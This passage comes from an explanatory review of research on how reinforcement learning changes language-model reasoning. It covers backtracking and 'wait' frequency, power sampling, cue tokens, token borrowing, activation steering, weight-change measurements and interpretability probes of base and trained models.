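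The team used a language model to look for four behaviors: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four far more often than Llama. During training, Qwen's checking and backtracking increased as its accuracy rose. Even Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, rarely backtracked.

That is only a correlation, since Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways. So before reinforcement learning, Gandhi and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written to display particular behaviors. After fine-tuning on examples with backtracking, Llama matched or overtook Qwen during reinforcement learning. Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% when the examples contained no reasoning, or only placeholder text of the same length, so the extra length alone had not helped.

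Llama improved just as much when the examples all showed the right behaviors but ended in wrong answers. It had evidently learned the behaviors, since the examples contained no correct solutions to copy.

When the examples showed all four behaviors, reinforcement learning increased Llama's checking and backtracking and reduced its subgoal setting and working backwards. The last two are less useful in a game where a player can try combinations quickly and check each one easily.

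Training on Countdown examples might help only with Countdown, so the team also tried general mathematical text. They selected web documents that contained the four behaviors, had a model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued pretraining Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. After reinforcement learning, this version also did about as well as Qwen. A version trained on the same amount of similar text with few of the behaviors improved little.

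This is the clearest evidence that a model's starting habits can cause later improvement. It also shows that these habits can come from outside reinforcement learning, since Llama learned to backtrack from text that stronger models had written or rewritten. Gandhi and colleagues also call such behaviors necessary, but one game with two small models can't establish that. Other base models have developed them without such preparation.

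### Where "wait" comes from

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced a single word through the training histories of many openly released models. They sampled answers to MATH-500 problems from 120 models and snapshots, and counted how often "wait" appeared per 1,000 tokens. Some of the results were:

| Starting model and training | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
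|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, zero-RL | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, zero-RL | 21.4% → 75.8% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B, zero-RL (the exception) | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| OLMo-3 7B, mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B, zero-RL | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

The study covers 18 zero-RL runs from base models that rarely wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. Some of these accuracy gains are inflated because the base model, such as Qwen2.5-32B, scores badly with the prompt used in the study. Related phrases such as "hmm" and "hold on" didn't take the place of "wait".

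OLMo-3, the successor to OLMo-2, started using the word during mid-training, when the developers added reasoning text written by other models. Fine-tuning on such text also led 13 of 14 models that started without the word to use it regularly. The remaining model, from Nvidia, began its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, presumably because its training examples did. These results show the stage of training at which models picked up the word, but not which documents they picked it up from.

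The exception is General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After reinforcement learning, it used the word about once in every 3,400 tokens, mostly for real corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." The same recipe left the word nearly absent in a larger Qwen3 model. Kou and colleagues suggest that the smaller model had learned this behavior from reasoning-heavy pretraining data but rarely produced it. That is plausible, but they can't confirm it without access to the data. The case shows that reinforcement learning can make a word more than a hundred times as common when the base model almost never writes it.

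When a base model already used "wait", reinforcement learning made the word more or less frequent depending on the recipe. The published zero-RL runs on OLMo-3 and Xiaomi's MiMo both made it more frequent. A different GRPO recipe, run for 400 steps from the same OLMo-3 base, made it slightly less frequent.

Kou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to remove the word "wait" from a model's output. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions whose sentences began with "Wait", after which the model wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the word did not appear in three million tokens. It also vanished when the team raised the length limit from 3,072 to 8,192 tokens. That makes it less likely that training removed the word only by favoring shorter answers, which was a concern because many of the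 fine-tuned model's answers had been too long to finish.

R1-Zero can fit this pattern, because its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, sometimes wrote "wait" and was pretrained on text that included answers by OpenAI's models. However, R1-Zero is about 20 times the size of the largest models that Kou and colleagues trained or compared in their zero-RL runs, and very large models may behave differently.

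### What the word signals

A model could write "wait" out of habit, so Kou and colleagues tested whether the word tracked real errors. They took the opening steps of a correct solution and made a copy with one arithmetic error. They had the model continue both versions and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences.

| OLMo-3 7B | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" with no error |
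|---|---|---|
| Before zero-RL | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After zero-RL | 73.7% | 25.4% |

They summarised the results with a measure from the psychology of perception:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that wrote "wait" equally often in both cases would score zero. OLMo-3 rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so training made the word a better signal of errors as well as a more frequent one. The base model's "wait" was already informative, since it appeared more than twice as often after an error.

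Even so, most uses of "wait" may follow correct steps. If one step in 20 contains an error, then after training, $0.05 \times 73.7\%$, or 3.7%, of all steps would be errors followed by "wait", and $0.95 \times 25.4\%$, or 24.1%, would be correct steps followed by "wait". Only about 13% of the uses would then follow an error, compared with 11% before training. The test also covers only arithmetic slips, and it measures whether the model reacts to an error, not whether the model corrects it.

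### Runs in which self-checking grows

A model can check its work without writing "wait". In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the same zero-RL recipe to ten base models and had GPT-4o label the behaviors in the models' answers to olympiad problems. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and backtracking rose from almost 0% of answers to about 50%. In one example, the trained model substituted its solution into the original expression, found that it failed, wrote "let's try another possibility" and reached the right answer. Checking also became three to four times as common in Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B.

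Kou and colleagues tested the same Mistral model and found that it almost never used "wait" before or after training. So the behavior can increase a great deal without the word, and a study that counted only "wait" would have missed the increase.

Mistral's problem-solving also improved in a way that sharpening doesn't easily explain. Zeng and colleagues found that the trained model stayed between 13 and 30 points ahead of its base model on two sets of competition problems, at every number of samples up to 128. In the models that Yue and colleagues tested, that lead usually shrank and then reversed as the number of samples grew. Mistral may be an exception, or its base model may overtake it beyond 128 samples.

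But a rate of almost zero doesn't mean the model had to invent the behavior. Zeng and colleagues trained on about 8,000 problems and sampled eight answers to each, so one pass produced about 64,000 answers. If only one in 1,000 contained a proper check, training would still have about 64 examples to reinforce. Textbooks also commonly advise substituting a solution back into the equation, so a base model has probably seen this many times. Combining that skill with a new attempt whenever the check fails would be composition.

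Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B showed little change in the same experiments, apparently because their outputs already contained frequent reflection. That result depends on the accuracy of GPT-4o's labels. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after zero-RL, and the share containing real revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. One language model's labels for the same sentences showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it mislabelled some of the base model's text as revisions. A second language model's labels agreed with the experts'. Similar errors by GPT-4o could have hidden an increase in the Qwen models, but would not have created the increase in Mistral.

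When reflection increases during training, it often does so gradually. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. Words such as "check" and "verify" became steadily more common over the first 1,800 steps. Some self-reflection was already visible at step 10, so the team concluded that there was probably no sudden "aha moment". However, they started from a model already tuned to follow instructions, not a base model.

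The subject of the training problems also matters. In *SRPO* (2025), a team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics alone, and its answers grew longer as it carefully checked and re-examined its steps. When they trained it on programming alone, the model often wrote the program straight away with little reasoning. These observations come from reading sample answers rather than systematic counts, but they fit the idea that training keeps whatever helps with the training problems.

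### Whether the checks help

Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's answers with self-reflection were not necessarily more accurate than those without. In the knights-and-knaves experiments, answers containing "verify" or "re-evaluate" scored higher than average, while those containing "recheck" or the unhyphenated "reevaluate" scored lower, though "reevaluate" almost never appeared. Since spelling can't change the quality of the reasoning, these differences are weak evidence about whether checking helps.

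Comparisons like these can even make a useful habit look harmful, because models tend to reflect more on hard problems. Suppose that reflection raises accuracy from 30% to 40% on hard problems and from 90% to 95% on easy ones. If 80% of the answers with reflection are to hard problems and 80% of the answers without it are to easy ones, overall accuracy is 51% with reflection and 78% without it. Reflection then appears to lower accuracy by 27 points, even though it helps on both kinds of problem.

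Experiments that change the behavior avoid this problem, and they show that the behavior's value depends on the task. Backtracking roughly doubled Llama's final score on Countdown, where equations are easy to check. On MATH-500, the small Qwen model became far more accurate while it stopped writing "wait" entirely. Kou and colleagues also cite earlier work in which preventing trained models from writing such words lowered their accuracy only a little.

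### Search or confirmation

Backtracking is search in the ordinary sense when a model generates a candidate, tests it against the target and uses the result to decide whether to continue. Suppose a model must make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 in a Countdown puzzle. It tries $(30-25)\times 4+3$, gets 23, notes that this is too low and then tries $(30-25+3)\times 4$, which is 32. This may not be search in the stricter sense that defines an optimizer.

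Now suppose the model finds the right equation at once and adds, "Wait, let me check. 8 times 4 is 32, so that's correct." According to earlier research that Kou and colleagues review, most reflection after a model reaches an answer only confirms the answer, as this passage does. But a passing check may still be a real test if the model would have tried something else after a wrong total, and it tests nothing only if the model would have approved any answer.

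The two cases can produce the same text, so researchers can't tell them apart by reading chains of thought. They have to change the candidate answer and see whether the model rejects it and then tries a different one. The planted-error experiments do part of this. They show that base models can react to mistakes and sometimes recover, and that reinforcement learning can make the reaction more reliable. The experiments don't measure how often a model's own checks change its final answer in normal use, or how often those changes improve it.

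Counting reflective words can also miss real search. Early in its Countdown training, Qwen2.5-3B wrote out its checks in sentences, such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". Gandhi and colleagues observed that it later mostly stopped writing these comments and tried one combination after another until it reached the target.

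## Drawing reasoning out of the base model without training it

If reinforcement learning only makes a base model's existing reasoning more frequent, using the base model better should give similar results without changing its weights. Researchers have tried changing how tokens are chosen, fixing the first word of the answer, borrowing tokens from the trained model and adjusting the base model's internal activity. Some of these methods use nothing from the trained model and others use it at every token, so their successes are not equally strong evidence of what the base model can do alone.

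### Power sampling

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes a method for sharpening a base model's distribution over answers directly, without training or an answer key. If the model gives a complete answer $y$ the probability $\pi_0(y)$, the method aims to draw answers in proportion to $\pi_0(y)^\alpha$, with $\alpha = 4$. An answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

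Lowering the temperature also favors probable text, but only one token at a time. Suppose an answer can open with A or B. A leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and B leads to two answers with probability 0.3 each. A temperature of 1/4 weights the openings by $0.4^4$ and $0.6^4$, so the model picks B 84% of the time. Power sampling weights each complete answer instead, which gives A a weight of $0.4^4$ and B a weight of $0.3^4 + 0.3^4$. It picks A 61% of the time because A leads to the most probable complete answer.

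Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only has to compare two texts at a time:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program keeps either the old version $y$ or the new version $y'$, depending on their probabilities.
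4. After ten attempted rewrites, the model adds another block, up to a limit of 3,072 tokens.

In step 3, the program accepts the new version with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi_0(y')^\alpha}{\pi_0(y)^\alpha}\cdot\frac{q(y \mid y')}{q(y' \mid y)}\right)$$

where $q$ is the chance of proposing one version from the other. If the rewrites came from the base model at its normal temperature, this would reduce to $(\pi_0(y')/\pi_0(y))^{\alpha-1}$, capped at 1. The program would then always accept a more probable version, and would accept one half as probable an eighth of the time.

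The results on MATH500 were close to those of reinforcement learning:

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |

Power sampling closed about 87% of the gap for the first model, but it generated nearly nine times as many tokens. It also beat GRPO on a set of programming problems, though the GRPO models had trained only on mathematics. Its coverage on MATH500 stayed at or above the base model's as the number of samples grew.

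But low temperature alone closed 67% of the gap, so the more elaborate method added much less than the headline comparison suggests. The choice of model and test also favours the method, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised much of MATH500. Memorised solutions tend to have high probability, so this kind of sampler may be especially good at finding them.

### When the probable answer is wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested power sampling on harder problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%, and then tried to recover that gain from the base model. Power sampling scored 13.75% on the 2025 exam, about the same as always taking the most probable token (13.33%). On the 2022 to 2024 exams, it scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling.

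Even on MATH-500, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain for three base models. Part of the contrast with Karan and Du comes from the baseline, since Zhang and colleagues measured the gain relative to sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which is already somewhat sharpened. The baseline can't explain all of the contrast, because Karan and Du's method still closed 61% and 70% of the remaining gap when measured from their low-temperature scores.

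The sampler itself may have failed on the long answers. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more of them ended in repetition. Zhang and colleagues kept the original 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block but allowed 8,192 tokens, which implies much longer blocks. Karan and Du had warned that longer blocks need more rewrites. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) reports better results from starting the rewrites where the model is uncertain about the next token. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar restriction on AIME, but it didn't help.

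A perfect sampler for the power distribution might do even worse. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, avoided the sampling problem by fine-tuning models to match that distribution directly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved, scoring 78.4% on MATH500 compared with 75.4% at low temperature, but the base version of the model began giving answers that were much too short.

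Short answers have an advantage because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. If a typical token has a probability of 0.9, a particular 200-token answer is about 38,000 times less probable than a particular 100-token one. Base models still write long answers because there are far more of them, but raising the probabilities to the fourth power increases that factor to about $2 \times 10^{18}$. Talwar and colleagues conclude that practical samplers avoid the collapse only because they never reach their target. A cruder method, which repeatedly kept the most probable four of 16 unfinished answers and copied them, scored 70.0% on MATH500 with the base model, compared with 70.6% for a recent power sampler.

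Favoring probable solutions can also make majority voting worse even when pass@1 improves. Suppose a model has three solutions that reach the correct answer, with a probability of 15% each, one wrong solution at 20%, and 35 other wrong solutions at 1% each, and that every wrong solution gives a different answer. The correct answer has 45% of the probability and wins a majority vote. With $\alpha = 4$, its share rises to 49%, but the main wrong answer rises to 51% and wins. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that power sampling lowered majority-vote scores in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 points.

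The AIME result is weak evidence against sharpening because power sampling, like any method that sharpens a model toward its own confidence, helps only where probable answers tend to be correct. Probable answers are often correct on MATH-500, where Qwen3-4B-Base is right 71% of the time, but usually wrong on AIME, where it is right 10% of the time.

### The opening word

Zhang and colleagues noticed that their trained model nearly always began with "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model's openings varied. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", with no other help, raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Forcing the longer opening "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%. The size of the effect is uncertain because the base model's score varied by about two points between runs.

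Some of the benefit may come from starting the answer properly. The base model's most likely first token was "Assistant" 43% of the time, a leftover from the prompt format.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found much larger effects. They listed 20 openings that a base model was likely to write, sampled answers after each, and chose the opening whose answers agreed with each other most often. They used neither an answer key nor a trained model. For OLMo-3 7B, the chosen opening was a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay". Starting answers with those two tokens raised MATH-500 accuracy from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%.

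In the paper's own training runs, reinforcement learning raised the probability of the OLMo opening from 0.14 to 0.65 and of the Qwen opening from 0.04 to 0.58. When OLMo's base model continued an opening written by the trained model, it matched the trained model's accuracy. The opening contains no mathematics, so the base model must have supplied all the reasoning. This is some of the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning sharpens what the base model already does.

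Starting an answer with "Okay" works because of what usually follows the word in the training text. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in OLMo-3's mid-training data. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of that data and repeated the mid-training. The resulting model scored 37.2% on MATH-500 when its answers started with "Chicken", compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited sample. It still scored 38.3% with "Okay", partly because the word was already a useful cue before mid-training.

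Where "Okay" is inserted also matters. Inserting it at the start of the first or second paragraph gave 69% to 71%, compared with 38% with no insertion, but inserting it in any of the next four gave only 23% to 30%.

These results may not carry over to models that have seen little reasoning text. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama 3.1 8B. "Alright" also accounted for only about a third of the gain on the AIME problems.

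### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

To find the rest of the gain, Zhang and colleagues built a decoder that runs both models at once. At every step, both models receive the same text so far and rank the possible next tokens. If they rank the same token first, the decoder samples a token from the base model as usual. Otherwise, it uses the trained model's top-ranked token.

One problem from the 2025 AIME is to count the ordered pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The equation factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y) = 0$, which gives one family of 67 pairs and another of 51. In one run, the decoder had added these to get 118. The base model's most likely next token was "###", which starts a new section heading. The trained model's was "Wait", so the decoder wrote that.

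The next step was to check whether the two families overlap. The base model generated most of this step, which involved solving both equations together, finding that they share only the pair (0, 0), and subtracting one to get the correct answer, 117. The trained model supplied 84 of the 2,085 tokens in the text. Alone, the base model failed this problem in all 16 attempts, two of which ended at 118, while the decoder succeeded in ten.

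Across all 120 problems, about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model:

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Share of the pass@1 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% | – |
| Base model starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% | 35% |
| The same, using the base model's first choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 36.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's first choice wherever the models disagree | 18.4% | 43.3% | 90.5% |
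| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% | 100% |

The third row shows that sampling less randomly at the same points isn't enough, and that the trained model's particular choices matter. Simple rules didn't reproduce those choices. Forcing "Wait" whenever the base model started a new heading after a formula lowered pass@1 to 4.5%. In the 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2% were opening or pause words such as "Wait".

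The decoder also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 tries per problem, it solved 67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Only its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, though its lead over the base model comes close. Choosing one model at random for each whole answer, with the odds set to match the decoder's pass@1, gave only 61.45%. So the trained model's choices can be useful on problems it rarely solves alone, and its coverage at large $k$ understates what training added. Each method got the same number of tries, but the decoder needs both models for every token.

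### How much a few tokens can carry

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes roughly the view that reinforcement learning changes very little if 4% of the tokens account for 90% of the gain, and describes the change as "sparse policy selection, not capability learning". It reports that fine-tuning a base model on its own answers, only at points where the model is uncertain, matches reinforcement learning in mathematics at a small fraction of the cost. This is good evidence that the full procedure is unnecessary, but this method still trains the model, so it could teach the same things as reinforcement learning.

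The decoder's design also nearly guarantees the high recovery rate, so the real finding is how rarely the two models disagree. Where their first choices differ, the decoder uses the trained model's. If it always wrote their shared first choice where they agreed, instead of sampling, its output would be exactly what the trained model writes when it always takes its own first choice.

Even 4% is a lot of help in a long answer. The decoder's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, about 250 of them from the trained model. If each replacement was a choice between two options, the replacements could carry 250 bits of information in total, while specifying an AIME answer takes only about ten. Most replacements probably don't matter, but if even ten do, they could combine like the improved steps in the earlier ten-step example, producing solutions that the base model would almost never write on its own.

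*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, examines two versions of Qwen2.5-32B trained by reinforcement learning. At more than 83% of positions in one and 98% in the other, training had hardly changed the probabilities for the next token. Fine-tuning the same base model on examples changed many more positions, so the routine nature of most text doesn't fully explain why reinforcement learning changed so few. Swapping tokens also worked in reverse, as putting a small share of the base model's choices into the trained model's answers lowered its accuracy to the base model's level.

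At the positions that changed, training mostly reordered tokens that were already plausible under the base model. That fits both sharpening and composition. However, the less restricted training method also overrode some of the base model's high-confidence predictions.

### Steering the base model's activations

A borrowed token could contain part of the solution, so a stricter test is to tell the base model only what kind of step to take. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by changing the base model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text.

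The researchers first used a reasoning model's activations to group sentences from its answers into five to 15 categories of reasoning step. For each category, they then trained a vector, a fixed list of numbers that could be added to the base model's activations to push it toward that kind of step. A small additional network set the strength of the push. To generate an answer, they ran both models together. Where the models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined the category, the program added the matching vector, and the base model wrote the token.

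They tested nine pairs of models. On three sets of mathematics problems, steering recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning, with only 5% to 12% of tokens steered. The published average for distillation is 11%, although that figure seems to include a model trained by both methods; the four purely distilled models average 8.5%. Some of the results on MATH500 were:

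| Base model | How the reasoning model was trained | Base | Steered | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

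The last two rows start from the same base model and end at similar scores, so neither the starting model nor the final score is likely to explain the difference between them. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation also changes the steps.

The reasoning model still supplies the "when", since it processes every token and determines where to steer and which vector to use. By a rough count, this steering could carry enough information to dictate a correct answer, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors couldn't. Choosing among ten vectors at each of 60 tokens in a 1,000-token answer allows about 200 bits. The vectors were also trained to make the base model produce the reasoning model's next token, so they may contain more than a general instruction such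 as "check this result".

In control experiments, picking the category at random cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28% in two of the pairs, and replacing the vectors with random ones made the base model worse. A model that learned only when to check, backtrack or set a subgoal could still have gained a great deal by combining skills it already had, because knowing when to do these things may be most of what it takes to search well.

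### New skill or a limit of the method

For the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning, steering did not recover 40% to 50% of the gap on MATH500. The base models could lack the missing skill, or the shortfall could equally reflect the method, since a few vectors added at one layer can't express every useful distinction between reasoning steps. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge the same uncertainty about distillation, where low recovery might mean that the model learned new kinds of step or that training the steering vectors failed to produce good ones. Steering recovered more of the gap for the larger distilled models than for the smaller ones, which would fit either explanation.

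*NeuReasoner* (Javadov, Aitkazinov et al., 2026) used structured prompts to elicit reasoning outside mathematics from Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode turned off. With large enough models, the prompts matched or beat the thinking mode on tasks such as updating probabilities and learning from rewards, but not on tests of risk-taking and decisions under uncertainty. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because both modes belong to the same heavily tuned model. The failures could also mean only that the prompts suited some tasks better than others.

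Token borrowing recovered much more of the gain: 90.5%, with a margin of error from 77% to 109%, so it may have recovered all of it. But it did this by copying the trained model's decisions, including any that depend on something training added. Interventions that use no help from the trained model are better evidence of what the base model could already do, and they recovered at most about a third of the gain on the hard AIME problems.

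## Comparing the networks before and after training

If the trained model can do something that better prompting or sampling can't get the base model to do, that ability must come from changes to the weights. Researchers have measured these changes and tracked how the network's internal activity shifts during training.

### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models with their starting points, weight by weight. In R1-Zero, 86% of the weights still matched DeepSeek-V3-Base after more than 8,000 training steps. Across all the models, between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same. Fine-tuning on examples left only 6% to 15% unchanged. (Several of the models had learned from human preferences instead of correct answers, but the pattern was similar.)

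The changed weights lay in nearly every part of the network. To find out whether updating the other weights mattered, the team repeated two training runs with those weights frozen. In both cases, every weight in the new model ended within 0.0001 of its value in the model from the original run, and the new model did at least as well on the tests.

These updates are probably small because of the text the model trains on, not because of reinforcement learning itself. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers, 91% of the weights stayed the same. A model already assigns fairly high probability to its own answers, so raising that probability takes only a small adjustment.

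Rounding also hides many changes. Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of less than half that can be lost to rounding. When Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made each update larger by raising the learning rate in *The Path Not Taken*, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Using a stricter count than the earlier one, they found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged.

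Even by the original figure of 14%, training changed about 94 billion of R1-Zero's weights.

### Which directions change

A count of changed weights doesn't show how much they matter to the network. For that, Zhu and colleagues split each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part responds to one pattern in the input, $v_i$, and produces one pattern in the output, $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The patterns of the strongest parts are the matrix's principal directions. Zhu and colleagues measured how far training rotated these directions and how much it changed the strengths.

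Reinforcement learning did little of either, even in a run of more than 3,000 steps and in models trained to use tools. Fine-tuning on examples did much more of both. *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, an informal forum post, reports a rotation of roughly 5 degrees for reinforcement learning and 50 for fine-tuning. The fairest comparison was between two models with similar mathematics scores, trained separately from Qwen3-14B-Base, one by each method.

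Small changes to weights can have large effects, so finding only small changes after reinforcement learning doesn't show that the model works as it did before. Suppose a matrix has only two strengths, 10 and 0.1, and training raises the weaker one to 0.6. The principal direction doesn't rotate, and the overall change in strengths is only 5% of their original size. But the matrix now responds six times as strongly to inputs along the weaker direction. If that direction carried a faint signal that the last step was wrong, it might start to affect what the model does next.

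Tiny weight changes also add up when they are in the same direction. If an output is a weighted sum of 4,096 inputs, each of size 1, moving every weight by 0.0001 in the same direction moves the output by 0.41. If the moves have random signs, the output typically moves by only about 0.006.

It is also hard to tell which abilities changed from where the weights changed. Zhu and colleagues rearranged the weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the network's outputs. When they trained this version, the updates in those layers overlapped with the original run's only as much as chance would predict, even though both networks started with exactly the same abilities. They take this as evidence that the base model's internal geometry steers the updates.

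According to the forum post, the weight studies show that reinforcement learning changes how readily a model does things, not what it can represent. A commenter replied that training could also connect existing parts in new ways, for instance by letting an error detector trigger backtracking. Such composition might take only a small update, and the weight measurements can't distinguish it from sharpening.

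### Which features change

To see what a model represents, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to express the model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. They then infer what each feature means from the text that activates it most.

Separately trained autoencoders produce different dictionaries, which makes it hard to compare a model at two points in its training. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* by training one autoencoder on activations from every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), then holding it fixed. They followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already tuned to follow instructions, through 600 steps of GRPO.

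The changes were gradual and largest near the model's output. The features that grew stronger mostly responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. Features for the people, objects and units in a problem grew weaker.

The test scores also pointed to formatting:

| | Starting model | After 600 steps | Starting model, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and in the required tags | 5.0% | 17.5% | 19.2% |
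| Correct in any format | 27.5% | 30.8% | 33.3% |
| Used the required tags | 9.2% | 53.3% | 60.0% |

If training had changed only how often the model used the tags, the first score would still have risen to about 15% ($0.275 \times 0.533$). Adding the strengthened features to the starting model's activations reproduced the gain without any training (last column).

In another experiment, Du and colleagues looked at 29 problems from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got all 29 wrong when it always chose the most probable token, and got them right after reinforcement learning. But the base model solved all 29 when given 64 samples per problem, and was right 23.5% of the time on a single sample. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning sharpened what the base model could already do, but only on problems that take a few steps.

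The study found changes beyond formatting. After another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy regardless of format reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the starting model. Du and colleagues consider this a modest but real gain in reasoning.

They also identified a small set of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing these features lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features made almost no difference. But holding the arithmetic features at a chosen level in the starting model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. The features already existed in the starting model but faded during an answer, while in the trained model they stayed active throughout, so training may have added a new mechanism that keeps them active.

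The method could easily have missed a mechanism like that. Du and colleagues measured the main changes at the last token of the question, before the model had written any reasoning, so a feature that appears only when the model abandons a failed attempt would not show up there. The autoencoder also left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained.

### Signals of reasoning errors

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) took correct GSM8K solutions by OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, inserted an arithmetic error in an early step and let the model continue. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to tell from the activations in a later step whether the solution contained an error. They repeated this at 13 checkpoints between reinforcement learning steps 200 and 2,600.

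The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random flawed example above a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the main type of error, the score stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 throughout, a range small enough to be noise. Scores for two other types of error were similarly flat.

A flat line could mean that the probe was too crude to detect a change. To check, Bangera and Gupta trained probes to tell early checkpoints from late ones. The probes scored 0.93 at the final answer, so training had clearly changed the model's activity there. On the reasoning steps, they did little better than chance, so they found almost no change.

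Pass@1 rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, though, so there was little improvement to explain. The first checkpoint came after 200 training steps, so an earlier change would not appear. The probes show only that information about errors is present, not that the model uses it. In the planted-error tests described earlier, zero-RL made OLMo-3 7B much more likely to write "wait" after a mistake. Both results could hold in the same model if training improves its response to an error signal it already has.

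### Thirteen features that seem to be new

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) seems to report the opposite result. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO for 58 steps and examined 29 checkpoints. They found 13 features whose "reasoning score" rose from near zero to clearly positive, and concluded that training had built reasoning behaviors the base model lacked.

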